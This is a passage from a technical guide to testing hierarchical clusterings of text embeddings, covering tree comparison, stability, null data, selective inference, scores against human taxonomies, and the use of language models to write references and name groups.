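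The two methods also find mostly different things. Rumbelow compared the highest-scoring tokens for each group with those for each feature. At most about a fifth of the groups had a close match among the autoencoder's features, and at most 6.7% of the features had a close match among the groups.

An example from Rumbelow explains why. Suppose the activation on a colour word contains a strong component for the colour, a weaker one for the language and a still weaker one for the word's grammatical role. Coarse clustering gives one group per colour, with French and English words together. Finer clustering splits each colour's group separately into French and English, so no group contains the French words for every colour and nothing else. An autoencoder can instead have a single feature for French that is active alongside any colour.

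A tree of clustered activations therefore shows which properties dominate the activations, and in what order. If colour sits above language in the tree, colour accounts for more of the distance between activations, but this doesn't mean that French red is a kind of red in the model. A feature graph can represent colour and language separately, but it depends on how the autoencoder divides the activations. Neither the tree nor the graph is evidence that the model uses the hierarchy in its computation. Rumbelow's groups also come in a flat list and, as with Leiden, groups from runs at different settings may not nest. Applying average linkage to the groups' averages, or hierarchical k-means to the activations, would give a proper tree.

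## Testing whether the tree is stable and better than chance

A tree may change when the items, the random seed or the encoder change, and data without any groups may produce a tree that looks just as good. These problems need separate tests. Average linkage has no random steps, so it returns the same tree every time it runs on the same vectors, even if the vectors are noise. But a real, faint division may appear in only half of the runs because each sample contains too few items to show it.

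### Comparing two trees

Testing stability requires a measure of how closely two trees agree. The single-linkage and average-linkage trees of the six words are a convenient example because they differ only in the position of "sparrow".

For any three items, a binary tree joins two first and leaves the third as the odd one out. Triplet agreement is the share of triplets for which both trees leave out the same item. Without "sparrow", the two trees have the same shape, so they agree on all ten triplets of the other five words. The ten triplets that include "sparrow" divide as follows.

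| The other two words | Triplets | Single linkage leaves out | Average linkage leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 1 | sparrow | sparrow |
| two of jaguar, car and truck | 3 | sparrow | sparrow |
| one of cat and dog, one of jaguar, car and truck | 6 | sparrow | jaguar, car or truck |

The trees therefore agree on 14 of the 20 triplets, or 70%. Two unrelated binary trees would agree on about a third, since each triplet has three possible odd ones out. On a scale where chance agreement scores 0 and identical trees score 1, these two trees score 0.55.

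A collection of 10,000 items has about 167 billion triplets, but a random sample is enough to estimate the agreement, as in *Reconstructing probabilistic trees of cellular differentiation from single-cell RNA-seq data* (2018). A sample of 10,000 triplets gives the agreement to within about 0.01. For an exact count, *Cache Oblivious Algorithms for Computing the Triplet Distance Between Trees* (2017) gives algorithms that run in time proportional to N log N for N items.

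Random triplets mostly test the top of the tree. If the root splits the items evenly, about three quarters of all triplets have two items on one side and one on the other, so the first split alone resolves them. Testing the lower branches requires sampling triplets from within each branch. Trees with more than two branches at a node leave some triplets unresolved. *Comparing and Aggregating Partially Resolved Trees* (2009) counts a triplet that only one of the two trees resolves as a partial disagreement, with a weight the user chooses.

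Cophenetic correlation compares two trees by their merge heights as well as their shape. The cophenetic distance between two items is the merge height of the smallest group that contains both. Cophenetic correlation is the correlation between these distances in the two trees, over all pairs of items. It is 0.76 for the two trees of six words. The same calculation can compare a tree with the original table of distances, which gives 0.83 for average linkage and 0.63 for single linkage. The standard significance test for a correlation doesn't apply here, because pairs that share an item are not independent.

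The Fowlkes-Mallows index compares the trees one level at a time. Cut both trees into k groups, and let P and Q be the numbers of pairs that share a group in the first and second tree, and S the number that share a group in both:

B(k) = S / √(PQ)

With three, four or five groups, the two trees give identical cuts, so the index is 1. With two groups, single linkage separates "sparrow" from the rest, which puts 10 pairs together, while average linkage puts 6 pairs together. Four pairs are in both sets, so the index is 4/√60 = 0.52. Random groups of the same sizes would also share four pairs on average, so the trees agree no better than chance at this level. The index should be reported with its chance value because 0.52 alone could be mistaken for moderate agreement.

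### A protocol for stability

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the usual ways of disturbing the data. One can draw subsamples, add noise, or cluster random projections of the vectors into fewer dimensions. Too large a change destroys the structure, and too small a change makes any result look stable. No rule settles the right amount, so it helps to try two subsample sizes. For a tree of embeddings, a reasonable protocol is as follows:

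1. Draw 50 random subsamples, each with 80% of the items. Repeat every step on each subsample, including centring, PCA and UMAP, and build a tree.
2. Return to the full collection and change the random seed at least five times.
3. Change one setting at a time, such as the number of components, the neighbour count or the linkage.
4. Repeat the work with at least two other encoders.
5. For each pair of trees, delete the items that are missing from either one, then compute triplet agreement and the Fowlkes-Mallows index at several levels.
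6. For each branch of the main tree, find the most similar branch in every other tree, and record their overlap (shared items divided by all items in either branch).
7. Do the same with null data.

Two subsamples of 80% share about 64% of the collection, which is enough to compare their groupings directly. Some researchers use subsamples that don't overlap and train a classifier to extend each grouping to the other half, but von Luxburg warns that nobody knows what bias this adds. The sixth step matters because a single average can obscure the fact that the animal groups stay the same across subsamples while everything else changes. The null data are necessary because instability tends to rise with the number of groups, even in data that has no real groups, so comparing raw scores across levels favours the coarse levels.

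The number of runs grows quickly. Cao and colleagues combined six encoders with different reductions and HDBSCAN settings to cluster job advertisements. This gave 3,780 configurations across all versions of the text, and they ran each one with five seeds. In most projects, researchers can test far fewer settings, provided they choose them before looking at the groups.

### How reproducible embedding groups have been

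Measurements suggest that changing only the random seed can move many items between groups. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, grouped 618 findings after reducing their embeddings with UMAP. Three seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 groups, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.727 between runs. *TriTopic* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 0.72, for standard topic-modelling programs, but it promotes a replacement for them.

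Ungrouped items may account for much of this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) clustered descriptions of AI agents with UMAP and HDBSCAN, then repeated the process with four other random seeds. The adjusted Rand index averaged 0.969 among descriptions that both runs grouped, but fell to 0.705 when ungrouped descriptions were included, mostly because descriptions moved into or out of the ungrouped set. A study that reports only the higher figure leaves out the items most likely to move.

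UMAP is one source of the variation. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *ibUMAP* that UMAP picks random pairs of items to push apart and moves them immediately, so each move depends on the order of the earlier ones. In one workflow, they linked the resulting differences between maps to changes in the groups that HDBSCAN found. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but only hides this variation.

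Settings can affect the groups more than seeds do. In *One note in three*, 24 combinations of three settings gave between 17 and 54 groups and left between 33 and 119 findings ungrouped. The researchers had decided in advance to look for 6 to 16 groups. No combination produced that few, so they kept the closest, which gave 17. They ended up with 17 groups partly because they wanted a short list.

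*ISBC* (2026) compared how 127,600 AG News articles were grouped using five encoders. For each encoder, it turned every article into 16 yes-or-no features and grouped the articles whose features were identical. The five groupings shared information, but their exact agreement was limited. This comparison is unusually strict because a single changed feature moves an article to another group, so ordinary clusters might agree better.

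These figures all describe flat groups. A tree could be more stable if most items only move between neighbouring branches, or less stable if the merges near the root change.

### Why a stable result can be wrong

Suppose the data contain three groups, two of them close together, and k-means has to form two clusters. With enough items, it joins the close pair every time. If the three groups are equally far apart, the pair it joins varies with the sample. Von Luxburg uses this contrast to explain a theorem about an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution. In large samples, this algorithm gives stable clusters whenever one solution is better than all the others, even if the number of clusters is wrong.

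Large collections make stability easier to achieve. In the same theory, the share of items that change groups between samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a cut through the middle of one long, continuous group will land in nearly the same place in every large sample, even though there is no gap there. Instability is more informative because it usually means that a boundary runs through a dense region, as when k-means is set to find three groups in data that has two and splits a different one from run to run.

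*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) adds a second condition to catch groups that are too broad. A good grouping should be stable, and no group should contain a stable division of its own. This helps decide where to stop reading down a tree, since a branch with a stable split inside it is not yet a lowest-level group. The rule does not help with the long continuous group, because its halves can also be split stably.

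*Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested whether repeatable topics match the true ones, using LDA, a topic model based on word counts. The researchers generated texts from known topics and fitted the model repeatedly. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true ones. Embedding clusters may behave differently, but they have their own repeatable errors. For example, if vector length determines the groups, as in the invoice study, it will do so in every subsample.

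### Scores that use only the distances

The question of chance needs a measure of how good a tree looks. Internal scores rate a cut using only the vectors or their distances. The most popular is the silhouette. For each item, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. In the six-word table, "jaguar" has an average distance of 0.31 from the vehicles and 0.39 from the animals, so its score is only 0.21. The average score over all six words is 0.55 for the two groups from average linkage and 0.05 for the two from single linkage, counting a word alone in its group as 0.

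Other scores favour other kinds of group.

| Score | What it compares | Better | Groups it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | Distance to an item's own group and to the nearest other group | Higher | Compact, round, similar in size |
| Davies-Bouldin | Scatter within two groups and the distance between them, for each group's worst neighbour | Lower | Compact, with distant centres |
| Calinski-Harabasz | Spread between groups and spread within them | Higher | Compact and round |
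| Dunn | The smallest gap between groups and the widest group | Higher | Compact, without outliers |
| DBCV | Density inside the groups and between them | Higher | Any shape, with sparse gaps in between |

*Composite Silhouette* (2026) warns that unequal group sizes can distort the silhouette, which is a problem for a hierarchy where some kinds have many more members than others. According to *Internal Evaluation of Density-Based Clusterings with Noise* (2025), the silhouette does not account for ungrouped items, while DBCV in effect scores each one as 0. A method can therefore get a high silhouette by leaving out every difficult item, but DBCV will penalise it for doing so.

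In *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025), the silhouette and DBCV were among the best scores, and most other density-based scores did worse. They are sensible defaults, but they don't identify one correct level, because very different numbers of groups can score almost equally well. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) clustered summaries of 1,891 papers and raised the minimum group size from 10 to 25. The number of groups fell from 31 to 12, while the silhouette only fell from 0.584 to 0.561. Nearly half the papers stayed ungrouped at both settings. In *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026), the two settings with the best DBCV scores, 0.358 and 0.341, gave 102 and 182 groups.

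A high score does not show that groups exist either. Splitting evenly spaced points on a line into two halves gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, which is higher than the score for the animals and vehicles, even though the line has no gap.

### Null data for a tree

The random categories that passed the test for right angles have already shown how much depends on null data. For trees, a good default is the same kind as in the earlier check, a bell-shaped cloud of random points with the embeddings' mean and covariance but no groups. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* gives the recipe:

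1. If the tree uses cosine distance, scale the embeddings to length 1.
2. Compute their mean μ and covariance Σ, and find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ.
3. For each null item, draw a vector ε of independent standard normal numbers and compute z = μ + Lε.
4. Scale the null items to length 1 if the real ones have been scaled.

The next step is to run the whole procedure on each null data set, including any UMAP reduction, and to compute the same score. If the real tree uses the best of 20 settings, each null tree must also use its best of 20. The p-value is then

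p = (1 + null trees that score at least as well) / (1 + all null trees)

With 199 null trees, the smallest possible value is 0.005.

A simpler null dataset shuffles each coordinate separately among the items. Von Luxburg describes this as a practical choice, but it destroys the correlations between coordinates. Embeddings can therefore do better than the shuffled data just because they are stretched in some directions. If a tree does better than the shuffled data but not the bell-shaped cloud, that is evidence that the coordinates are correlated, but not that the items form groups.

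The cloud can also fail to match the real data's covariance, because scaling to length 1 changes it slightly. One can check the mismatch by comparing the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², of the null and real data, where the λ are the variances along the principal components. For word2vec, the null data's ratio differed from the real one by 13 standard deviations, though in a direction that made the test stricter. When there are too few items to estimate the covariance well, it is again simplest to reduce the dimensions first, because the alternative, mixing in some equal variance in every direction, makes the cloud too round.

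Small differences from the null data are weak evidence. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, two random subsets of the same embeddings differed by three null standard deviations, so the study treats differences of up to about seven standard deviations as provisional. A single group can also differ from a bell-shaped cloud because it is lopsided or curved, even if it contains no subgroups.

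### Why an ordinary test fails after clustering

An ordinary t-test on the averages of two branches can't show that the branches are distinct, because the test assumes that the groups were defined without looking at the data, and the branches were built from that same data. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from one bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split them at 0. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. A t-test puts these averages about 13 standard errors apart, although all the numbers come from the same source.

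Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) explain in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that the problem remains even if we split the sample, clustering half the items, then assigning the other half to the nearest groups and testing only that second half. In the example, this splits the new numbers at 0 as well, so the two groups again have different averages. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) makes the same point about k-means.

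Gao and colleagues change the question the p-value answers. Among data sets for which the method would return these same two groups, how often would the centres be at least this far apart if the true averages were equal? They calculate this by sliding the two groups together or apart along the line between their centres, while keeping everything else fixed, and finding the distances at which the clustering still returns both groups. If D is the distance between the centres and S is this set of distances, then

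p = P(D ≥ observed distance and D in S) / P(D in S)

Without the condition, D is distributed as σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) times the length of a vector of q independent standard normal numbers. Here σ is the noise in each dimension, q is the number of dimensions, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes.

In one of their illustrations, the centres are 4 apart, and average linkage still finds the groups at any distance of at least 2.8. If the multiplier is 1, then in two dimensions P(D ≥ t) = e^(−t²/2), so the ordinary p-value is e^(−8), or about 0.0003. The corrected p-value divides this by P(D ≥ 2.8), which gives e^(−8)/e^(−3.92), or about 0.017. If average linkage found the groups only at distances of at least 3.9, the corrected p-value would be about 0.67. The test therefore has little power when a slight shift would have changed the clustering.

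Gao and colleagues simulated 150 items with no groups, drawing 2,000 data sets for each combination of three noise levels and 2, 10 or 100 dimensions. With average, centroid, single and complete linkage, the corrected p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. With three real groups, average and complete linkage had the most power and single linkage the least.

They also clustered 600 blood cells of one type into three groups using Ward's rule. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of groups, while the corrected p-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. For a mixture of three cell types, all three corrected p-values were below 10⁻²⁷. However, the corrected test can miss real differences. In a set of 107 penguins, it rightly found no difference between two groups of the same species, but it missed three of the five differences between groups of different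 species.

### Testing the splits in order

A tree has many splits, and testing each at the 5% level would produce many false positives. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, start at the root and work down. At each split, they fit a bell-shaped cloud to the items below it, draw many null data sets from that cloud, and cluster each one in the same way. They then compare how tight the two resulting groups are:

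cluster index = squared distances to the two group centres / squared distances to the overall centre

The null data go through the same clustering, so their two groups are also as different as the method can make them. This removes the ordinary test's bias toward finding a difference.

The procedure tests a split only if the one above it was significant, and it lowers the cutoff for smaller branches:

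cutoff = 0.05 × (items in the branch − 1) / (all items − 1)

In a tree of 1,001 items, a branch of 101 needs a p-value below 0.005. Estimating p-values by counting null data sets would require thousands of them for small branches, so Kimes and colleagues also fit a normal distribution to the null indices and calculate the p-value from its tail.

In their reported simulations of a single cloud in 1,000 dimensions, the procedure produced no false positives in any of six settings, each with 100 data sets. A test at the 5% level can produce about five per 100, so the procedure was conservative. The next table shows how often each method found exactly three groups, out of 100 data sets with 50 items per group. Pvclust is an older program that resamples the measurements and checks whether each group reappears.

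| Arrangement of centres | Distance between neighbours | Cluster index | Merge height | Pvclust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 8 | 66 | 5 | 0 |
| Line | 12 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| Line | 20 | 99 | 79 | 13 |
| Triangle | 8 | 84 | 4 | 0 |
| Triangle | 12 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Triangle | 20 | 100 | 100 | 52 |

Two items from the same group are typically about 45 apart in this space, so a distance of 8 between group centres is hard to detect. The cluster index is the better score. The procedure was also run on gene activity in 300 tumours of three types, where it accepted the two splits that separated the types and rejected every further split.

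*Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* builds the tree from the bottom up. At each step, it chooses a pair of groups to merge with probability proportional to e^(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the groups and τ sets the amount of randomness, rather than always merging the closest pair. Because the probability of each merge is known, the method can correct the p-values exactly for any linkage. It stops at the first merge that joins two significantly different groups.

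On 2,000 data sets of 30 points without groups, uncorrected p-values led to at least one false division in 60.8% of cases. Corrected p-values reduced this to between 0.45% and 0.80%, depending on the amount of randomness (τ). The method usually had more power than the test by Gao and colleagues, and a small τ hardly changed the groups. However, it only guards against finding too many groups, and it can still find too few. On the penguin data, it usually found two groups where there are three species, and those two groups were stable over 500 randomised runs. The experiments also didn't test a merge if either group had 10% of the items or fewer. In a tree of 10,000 texts, that limit would leave most merges untested.

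None of these experiments used neural embeddings, whose groups need not be bell-shaped. The simulation at each split is the easiest method to adapt to embeddings, because it allows a different covariance in every branch and needs no separate estimate of the noise. With average linkage, however, the split at the root may separate only a single outlier. Such a split will rarely be significant, and the procedure then stops before it reaches the real groups, so it is best to remove outliers first. In a collection of 100,000 texts, the procedure is likely to accept too many splits, because even a slight departure from a bell shape becomes significant. Reports should therefore give the cluster index and its average in the null data beside each p-value, to show how large the difference is.

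## Comparing the tree with human categories

A tree can be stable and score better than its null data while grouping texts by length or language. To find out whether its groups match categories that people use, researchers compare it with a reference taxonomy. The reference must not influence the tree, so it is best to fix all the settings and record which reference, score and levels to use before making the comparison. If choosing a setting requires labels, researchers can use half of the categories to choose it and the other half to score the tree.

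### Scoring one level

A cut gives a flat set of groups, which one can compare with flat labels. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) does this by counting pairs of items. Let A be the number of pairs that share a group in the cut, B the number that share a category in the reference, and S the number that share both:

ARI = (S − E) / [(A + B)/2 − E], with E = AB / (number of all pairs)

E is the average value of S after shuffling the labels among the items, which is why chance agreement scores about 0.

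Cutting the average-linkage tree of the six words into two groups puts "cat", "dog" and "sparrow" in one and "jaguar", "car" and "truck" in the other. If the reference labels "jaguar" as an animal, then A = 6, B = 7 and S = 4. There are 15 pairs, so E = 42/15 = 2.8 and the index is 1.2/3.7 = 0.32. If the reference labels "jaguar" as a vehicle instead, the index for the same tree is 1.

Mutual information measures how much knowing an item's group reduces the uncertainty about its category. It uses the entropy of a grouping, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of items in each group:

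MI = H(cut) + H(reference) − H(both)

H(both) treats every combination of group and category as a separate group. Normalized mutual information (NMI) usually divides MI by the average of the first two entropies. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) first subtracts the value expected for shuffled labels:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy − expected MI)

With "jaguar" as an animal, MI is 0.318, the average entropy is 0.665 and the expected MI is 0.127. NMI is therefore 0.48 and AMI is 0.36.

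Romano, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI for references with large categories of equal size, and AMI for unbalanced references with some small categories. Small categories hardly affect ARI because it counts pairs of items, and a category of 10 items contains only 45 pairs, compared with 499,500 in a category of 1,000. All three scores ignore how categories are nested, so putting "sparrow" with the mammals lowers them as much as putting it with an equally large group of trucks.

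### Scoring the whole tree

Dendrogram purity scores all levels of the tree at once. For each pair of items in the same category, it finds the smallest group in the tree that contains both and calculates the share of that group's members that belong to the category. The score is the average of these shares. If "jaguar" is labeled an animal, there are seven such pairs. For four of them, the smallest group contains only members of their category. The other three pair "jaguar" with another animal, and the smallest group containing both is the whole tree, where four of the six words are animals. The score is (4 × 1 + 3 × 4/6)/7 = 0.86. If "jaguar" is labeled a vehicle, the score is 1.

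Two definitions are in use. *Hyperbolic Continuous Structural Entropy for Hierarchical Clustering* (2025) averages over pairs, as above. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) draws a random item first and then a second item from its category, which gives large categories less weight than the first definition does. On the six words, the second definition gives 0.89. Neither definition corrects for chance, and shuffling the labels gives an average of 0.72 under the first, so the score of 0.86 is only 0.14 above chance.

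Dendrogram purity also does not measure how the tree arranges the categories. *Objective-Based Hierarchical Clustering of Deep Embedding Vectors* (2020) points out that a tree can have a perfect score even if the hierarchy above the true categories is arbitrary. Suppose a tree has pure groups of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, all large and equal in size, but joins cats with trucks and dogs with cars. Its purity is 1 for the four narrow categories but about 0.75 for animals and vehicles. If the reference has several levels, calculating the score for each is worthwhile.

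Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or renames a node. Deleting a group moves its members up a level. For example, a reference might have only two groups below the root, animals and vehicles. If we ignore group names and the reference lists "jaguar" as a vehicle, the average-linkage tree needs two changes, which delete the cat-dog and car-truck groups. If the reference lists "jaguar" as an animal, the tree needs two more, to remove "jaguar" and insert it among the animals. The distance is therefore above zero even where ARI and dendrogram purity are perfect, since a binary tree has levels that most references lack. Deleting a group of two also counts the same as deleting a group of 10,000.

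*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalized version that also compares group names by meaning. It tests two automated methods against eight human-made taxonomies of software problems. The results below are for a four-level taxonomy of quantum software issues.

| Method | Categories, relative to the human taxonomy | Human categories roughly recovered | Structural similarity, out of 100 |
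|---|---|---|---|
| Language model groups the texts | 3.34 times as many | 96% | 18 |
| Embedding clusters, which a language model names and arranges | 0.90 times as many | 79% | 28 |

The first method found more of the human categories partly because it proposed so many. Nakashima and colleagues also gave both methods the number of levels and categories in the human taxonomy, which partly explains why the second method matched it closely in size.

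| Score | What it misses |
|---|---|
| ARI | Nesting, and most errors in small categories |
| NMI | Nesting, and the agreement expected by chance |
| AMI | Nesting |
| Dendrogram purity | The arrangement of the categories, and the agreement expected by chance |
| Tree edit distance | The number of items that each error affects |

None of them uses the merge heights.

### Errors that raise the score

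The next table scores every level of the average-linkage tree, with "jaguar" as an animal.

| Groups in the cut | ARI | NMI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NMI is higher for six single words than for the two groups of three, although the single words aren't grouped. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, explain that putting every item in its own group gives the largest possible mutual information with any reference. NMI divides this by the average entropy, which lowers the score for single items but not to zero. AMI and ARI do give zero here, but *FastAMI* (2023) reports that even AMI tends to favour larger numbers of groups in comparisons of many groupings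 with the same reference.

Reporting only the best level is another common error. The best ARI in the table is 0.32, but a cut with one more group scores 0.04. As with the density trees of text collections, which level scores best depends on how broad the labels are. A fair test shuffles the labels many times, takes the best score over all levels each time, and compares the real best score with these. Of the 15 ways to choose which two of the six words are vehicles, six give a best ARI of at least 0.32, so the result is no evidence of agreement, which is unsurprising with only six words.

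The same problem arises when researchers choose among a model's layers. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, clustered 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments and compared the groups with 34 human categories, such as furniture and birds. Across more than 40 language models, the average AMI was about 0.45 for the vectors in the input layer and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Some of this difference probably comes from context and some from picking the best of many layers. The researchers also set the number of groups to the number of human categories. The scores are still well above chance and a useful guide to what to expect from common words.

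Excluding ungrouped items from the score can raise it even more. If a method leaves "jaguar" ungrouped, the remaining five words match the reference perfectly, and ARI rises from 0.32 to 1. As with density trees, the score should therefore be reported with its coverage.

### ReTreever's two checks

*Hierarchical Retrieval at Scale* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ReTreever, a search system that passes the output of a fixed encoder through a binary tree with ten levels of splits and 1,024 leaves. At each split, a trained function gives the probability of going left or right. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Training on matching pairs, such as a question and the passage that answers it, adjusts the splits so that the two items in a pair reach similar leaves while unrelated items spread out.

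In the first check, Gupta and colleagues drew random pairs of documents and found the deepest group in the tree that contained both. In all four text collections, the average cosine similarity of the pairs rose with the depth of that group. The check used no human categories. Because the similarities came from the same encoder whose embeddings were used to build the tree, the result shows that the tree broadly preserves the encoder's distances.

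Untrained splits would also produce such a rise. If a random plane through the origin divides the embedding space, two vectors at an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side with probability 1 − θ/180. This probability is 80% for a cosine of 0.8 and 56% for a cosine of 0.2. After five random splits, 32% of the similar pairs are still together, compared with 6% of the dissimilar ones. Only a tree with documents placed in its leaves at random would show no rise. A useful comparison would therefore include a tree of the same shape with random planes at its splits.

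The second check compared the tree with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. NMI rose with every level and reached about 0.8 at the deepest. Almost any tree would show this rise, though Gupta and colleagues take it as a sign of progressively finer categories. Two groups can't distinguish 1,000 classes, so a tree that never divided a class between groups would score about 0.18 after the first split, 0.67 after the fifth and nearly 1 after the tenth, regardless of the order in which it separated the classes.

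Gupta and colleagues give 0 as the baseline for NMI, which is too low for a tree with 1,024 leaves. Placing images in the leaves at random would give about 0.07 for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and about 0.44 for its 50,000 validation images, because each leaf would then hold only about 49 images. A random tree's score would therefore also rise, but it would stay well below 0.8.

The final score of 0.8 has a different weakness, because the class labels helped build the tree. To make training pairs for ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues matched each image with 100 others from the same class. The score therefore shows how well the training worked. One could test whether the method discovers classes by training on 500 of them and computing AMI on the other 500.

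NMI with the class labels is also a weak test of the upper branches, some of which are odd. One group contains elephants and cocktail shakers, and another contains ski masks and a brightly coloured fish called the rock beauty. In both cases the next split separates the two classes, so the deepest level can still score well. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, so Gupta and colleagues could have compared the upper groups with WordNet's broader categories. They explain the odd groups by appearance, saying that a shaker can resemble an elephant's trunk and that the masks share the fish's colours. If that is right, the tree is organised by appearance rather than by kinds of thing.

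### Several valid taxonomies

A serious objection to all these scores is that low agreement may mean the tree follows a different but valid organisation. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of animal pictures, which can be sorted by colour as well as by species. The insurance conversations in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) can be sorted by the underwriter's task or by the type of business insured.

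People also disagree about how to group texts. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) had two people independently sort samples of about 30 texts. Their groupings had an ARI of 0.91 for texts about cities, but −0.001, no better than chance, for scientific papers from arXiv. A paper on learning from sound and video could reasonably go under computer vision, machine learning or audio processing. Embedding models scored up to 84.6 out of 100 against arXiv's own subject labels, on a measure equivalent to NMI, while the people averaged 49.2. The sample is small, but it suggests that a tree can closely match an official taxonomy without matching the groups that readers would form.

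A tree can also combine two ways of organising the same texts. For example, 100 insurance texts might cover two types of business and two tasks, with 25 texts for each combination. The tree might split them first by business and then by task.

| Cut | ARI with business labels | ARI with task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 1 | −0.01 |
| Four groups | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The tree separates the tasks perfectly within each business, but someone who had only the task labels and looked only at the top split would conclude that it had missed them.

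A tree that matches human categories poorly may still reflect another valid organisation, but this can't excuse every mismatch. If every low score counted as a sign of another valid organisation, no result could count against the tree, and it would not be a finding. Anyone who proposes an alternative has to name it and test it. They can look for the organising principle in one half of the items, write it down as a labelling rule, and ask people who haven't seen the tree to label the other half. The tree should then agree with these labels clearly better than with shuffled ones.

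Testing against more references also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. With 20 unrelated references and a cutoff of 5% for each, that chance is 64%. Dividing the cutoff by the number of references corrects for this. If no named reference passes, the tree may still describe how the encoder arranges the items, but there is no support for calling its groups categories of meaning.

Some references are also unsuited to embeddings. In Nakashima and colleagues' study, clustering embeddings produced good categories when the topic was explicit in the text, but did worse when the categories depended on causes that a reader has to infer, such as why a software build fails only occasionally. Two failures with the same cause may have little wording in common. A low score on such a reference reflects the limits of similarity more than the quality of the clustering method.

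### References written by language models

Taxonomies take people a long time to build. Nakashima and colleagues cite a project that spent 328 hours on two taxonomies of 687 coding errors, whereas automated methods take minutes to hours. A language model can also write a reference taxonomy for a collection that has none, as Claude did for the test of SAFARI. But the language model and the encoder may have learned from similar text. If both associate "jaguar" mainly with cars, the tree and the reference will agree because of that shared association, whether or not people classify jaguars that way.

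Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Its data could not separate shared training from other causes, such as unstated conventions among the human raters.

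These studies concern answers and ratings, so they are only indirect evidence about trees. Golde, Jedema and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies*. They had Claude models rewrite three human taxonomies, then trained a small encoder to classify texts with each version. The best rewritten taxonomies raised the average F1 score from 0.608 to 0.625, but the encoder's embeddings matched parents with their children less well in the rewritten taxonomies than in the human ones. So a model-written reference is not always closer to an encoder's geometry. It can still be very different from a human one. In a taxonomy of scientific fields with 145 categories at its second level, one Claude model moved 138 categories to new parents.

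Shared associations can be tested with triplets:

1. Draw 1,000 triplets of items and ask several people which item in each is the odd one out.
2. Find the odd one out in the tree and in the model-written reference, and drop triplets that either leaves unresolved.
3. Keep the triplets where the tree and the reference both differ from the majority of people.
4. Count how often the tree and the reference give the same answer.

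Each of these triplets has two minority answers, so unrelated errors would match about half the time. Suppose 120 triplets remain and the answers match in 90, or 75%. This could reflect associations shared by the encoder and the language model, or wrong answers that also tempt people. The control is how often people who disagreed with the majority on the same triplets gave the tree's answer. If they gave it 73% of the time, ambiguous items explain nearly all of the match. If they gave it only 50% of the time, the encoder and the language model probably share associations that people lack.

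The same human answers can show whether the language model is a good enough substitute for people on this material. When Nakashima and colleagues first checked language models' ratings of taxonomy quality, three of the five models agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The other two models showed little or no agreement with the raters.

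## Naming the groups and testing whether people understand them

A clustering method produces groups without names. People rarely have time to read thousands of groups, so researchers usually have a language model name them. Many readers see little of the tree except these names. Each name is a claim about which items belong in the group, so readers can test it.

### From members to names

A good name covers a group's members and excludes the members of neighbouring groups. Suppose a tree has a group of birds beside a group of mammals. A language model given only "sparrow", "robin" and "finch" may name the first group "animals", which is also true of the mammals. If it is also given "squirrel" and "mouse" as examples from outside the group, it is more likely to choose "birds". The model also needs borderline members. If the group contains "bat", then either the name "birds" is wrong or "bat"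 is misplaced, and a sample of only typical members would miss the problem.

A reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside a fifth of each group's members for testing.
2. From the rest, choose about 20 members near the group's centre, 20 at random, and 10 that lie closest to a sibling group.
3. Add about 20 members of the sibling groups, including some near the border, and mark them as outsiders.
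4. Ask a language model for a short name and a one-sentence rule for membership, and allow the answer "no common theme".
5. Name each parent from its children's names and a few members of each child, using the parent's own siblings for contrast.

### Clio, HERCULES and naming by questions

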